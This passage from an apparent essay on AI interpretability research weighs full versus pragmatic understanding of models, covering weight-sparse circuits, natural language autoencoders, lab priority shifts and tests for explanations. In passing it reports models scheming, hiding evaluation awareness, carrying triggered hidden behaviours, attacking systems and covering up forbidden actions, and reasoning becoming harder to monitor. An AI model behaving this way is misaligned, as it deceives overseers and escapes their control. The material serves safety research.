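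That check needed no circuit. Changing the prompt was a better test than reading the reasoning because it intervened on the suspected cause. But the idea came from what the model had written, so the method would be much harder to use on a model that reached the same decision without writing down its reasoning.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, thinks it is too early to give up on full understanding. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives little information, and the combined results can mislead. A debugger, by contrast, shows many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in a similar way when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (hiding its real aims from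 its developers).

Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will keep working, or at least of getting a warning before it fails. For example, the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 worked, but nobody knows exactly why, so nobody can say in advance whether the same approach will work on the next model.

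Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks objective feedback, and suggests measuring two things:

- **Quality of descriptions.** Replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its description, and check whether the model still performs as well.
- **Faithfulness of circuits.** Apply causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check whether performance survives.

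Gao says the strictest versions of such tests currently give every method exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means nobody has come close to full understanding, even by its supporters' standards. Gao thinks researchers should give rigorous work more credit, because results from a stricter test look no more impressive than older ones.

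As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit with circuits in weight-sparse models. The older circuit has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of 26 heads, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer work builds more interpretable models instead of interpreting existing ones. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much less clear than those in the selected circuits. Gao hopes that researchers would learn how to build larger interpretable models from one on the scale of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

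A commenter on Gao's argument questioned what "full understanding" could mean:

- If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold.
- If the person only has to answer one question at a time, and may take as long as necessary, the problem remains. To be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.
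- If it only means answers that are much more reliable than those of simpler methods, it is a reasonable aim but hardly different from the pragmatic one. The commenter had become less optimistic even about this, because of self-repair and components that oppose one another.

Because of the second point, guarantees are much harder than other uses of interpretability. A person can often find the cause of one error by studying a small part of the model, but to show that an error never happens, they must know that no other part can produce it. The commenter still wants people to pursue ambitious work, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

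### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay from May 2026, argues that Google DeepMind's approach combines two aims that conflict in practice: learning something true about how a model works, and improving a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives users. A method can succeed at either without the other. The essay predicts that the second aim will displace the first, because a better score is easier to recognise as progress. Interpretability researchers also face an unfair comparison, since they spend time and computing power studying a model's internals and then compete with simpler methods that ignore those internals. The essay therefore expects projects to survive if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

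*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method that the essay uses as its example. The method uses two copies of a language model. One turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The researchers train both together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. The descriptions become more informative during training, although the training doesn't reward them for being readable or true.

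According to the essay, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. The first copy, which writes the description, is a capable language model, so it might describe thoughts that the activation does not contain. An auditor who relied on the description could be reading that copy's guesses about the model.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a mechanism, but the method has worked better in practice than the essay suggests. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with access to the method's descriptions did better than those with other tools. The descriptions therefore seem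 useful for suggesting hypotheses, provided that researchers check those hypotheses in another way.

In the public discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter raised the related objection that concentrating on impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that incremental work can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if it never solves the whole problem.

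How much the two aims conflict depends a lot on which tasks researchers choose. Google DeepMind's proposal allows tasks that test understanding directly. In one such exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Another possible task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that will alter the model's behaviour in a predicted way. Although Tony Wang and colleagues regarded their project as mostly a failure, the California Attack would count as a success on this kind of task, but not on one that only measures whether errors decrease.

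### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The interpretability team had concentrated on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in words and on finding the root causes of unwanted actions. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise, including descriptions at levels other than individual components.

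One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes make the need for methods that inspect internal activations more urgent. They also weaken the case for relying on simple methods such as the one that explained Gemini's behaviour, which depended on the model writing down its confusion.

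Another reason is that AI systems have begun to cause incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators, who also have to explain their findings to the public, want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its context led to the decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability, and they are much narrower than the question of how the model works as a whole. The team has put considerable effort into such investigations. But it also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which requires knowledge beyond single incidents.

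Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind stressed disappointing progress, whereas Lindsey put more weight on the urgent needs of current safety work. A company can reasonably prefer research that produces useful results within 18 months even if fully understanding models is possible in the long run, so these decisions are not strong evidence that the obstacles to full understanding are permanent.

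### Matching the explanation to its purpose

An explanation meant to predict failures can leave out most of the model, but it has to work on inputs the analyst did not use to develop it. testingthewaters suggests testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt, and also recommends trying unusual inputs, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. High scores on ordinary text are not enough. The neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predict well whether a neuron will fire, but this is not the same as predicting when the model will make a mistake.

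To find the cause of a behaviour in one case, investigators need to identify only the parts or circumstances that made the difference. Researchers can practise on models with planted behaviours, because they know the right answer. Shone and Dunlap did this by comparing the neurons of a further-trained model with those of the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including ones that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Real incidents have no known answer to check against, so investigators have to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

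The steering of Sonnet 4.5 showed that changing a behaviour can take very little understanding. It is harder to know whether the change is as deep as it appears. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on a test of that knowledge, but most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which an analyst could not have learned from the scores alone.

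Guarantees are the most demanding, because they have to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Ordinary testing can limit the average failure rate. If a model passes *n* independent random tests and its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

so 3,000 tests without a failure suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 0.1% on similar prompts. But such tests provide no protection against someone who searches for the rare prompt that fails. If the tests had included only ordinary system prompts, they would never have contained the words "from California".

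In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Both leave room for less complete explanations that make models safer without proving them safe.

| Purpose | How complete the explanation has to be | Evidence that it is complete enough |
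|---|---|---|
| Predict a failure | It covers the rule that the model follows and the conditions under which the rule goes wrong | It correctly predicts errors on new kinds of input, including errors that a person would not expect from reading the prompt |
| Find a cause | It covers whatever made the difference in the case under investigation | Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and similar changes elsewhere do not |
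| Change a behaviour | It identifies something that controls the behaviour, and the main side effects of altering it | The change holds on unfamiliar prompts, leaves other abilities intact and survives attempts to bring the old behaviour back |
| Guarantee a behaviour | It covers every part of the model that could affect the behaviour on any permitted input | A proof covers all those inputs, since a failed search for exceptions may only mean that the search was too weak |
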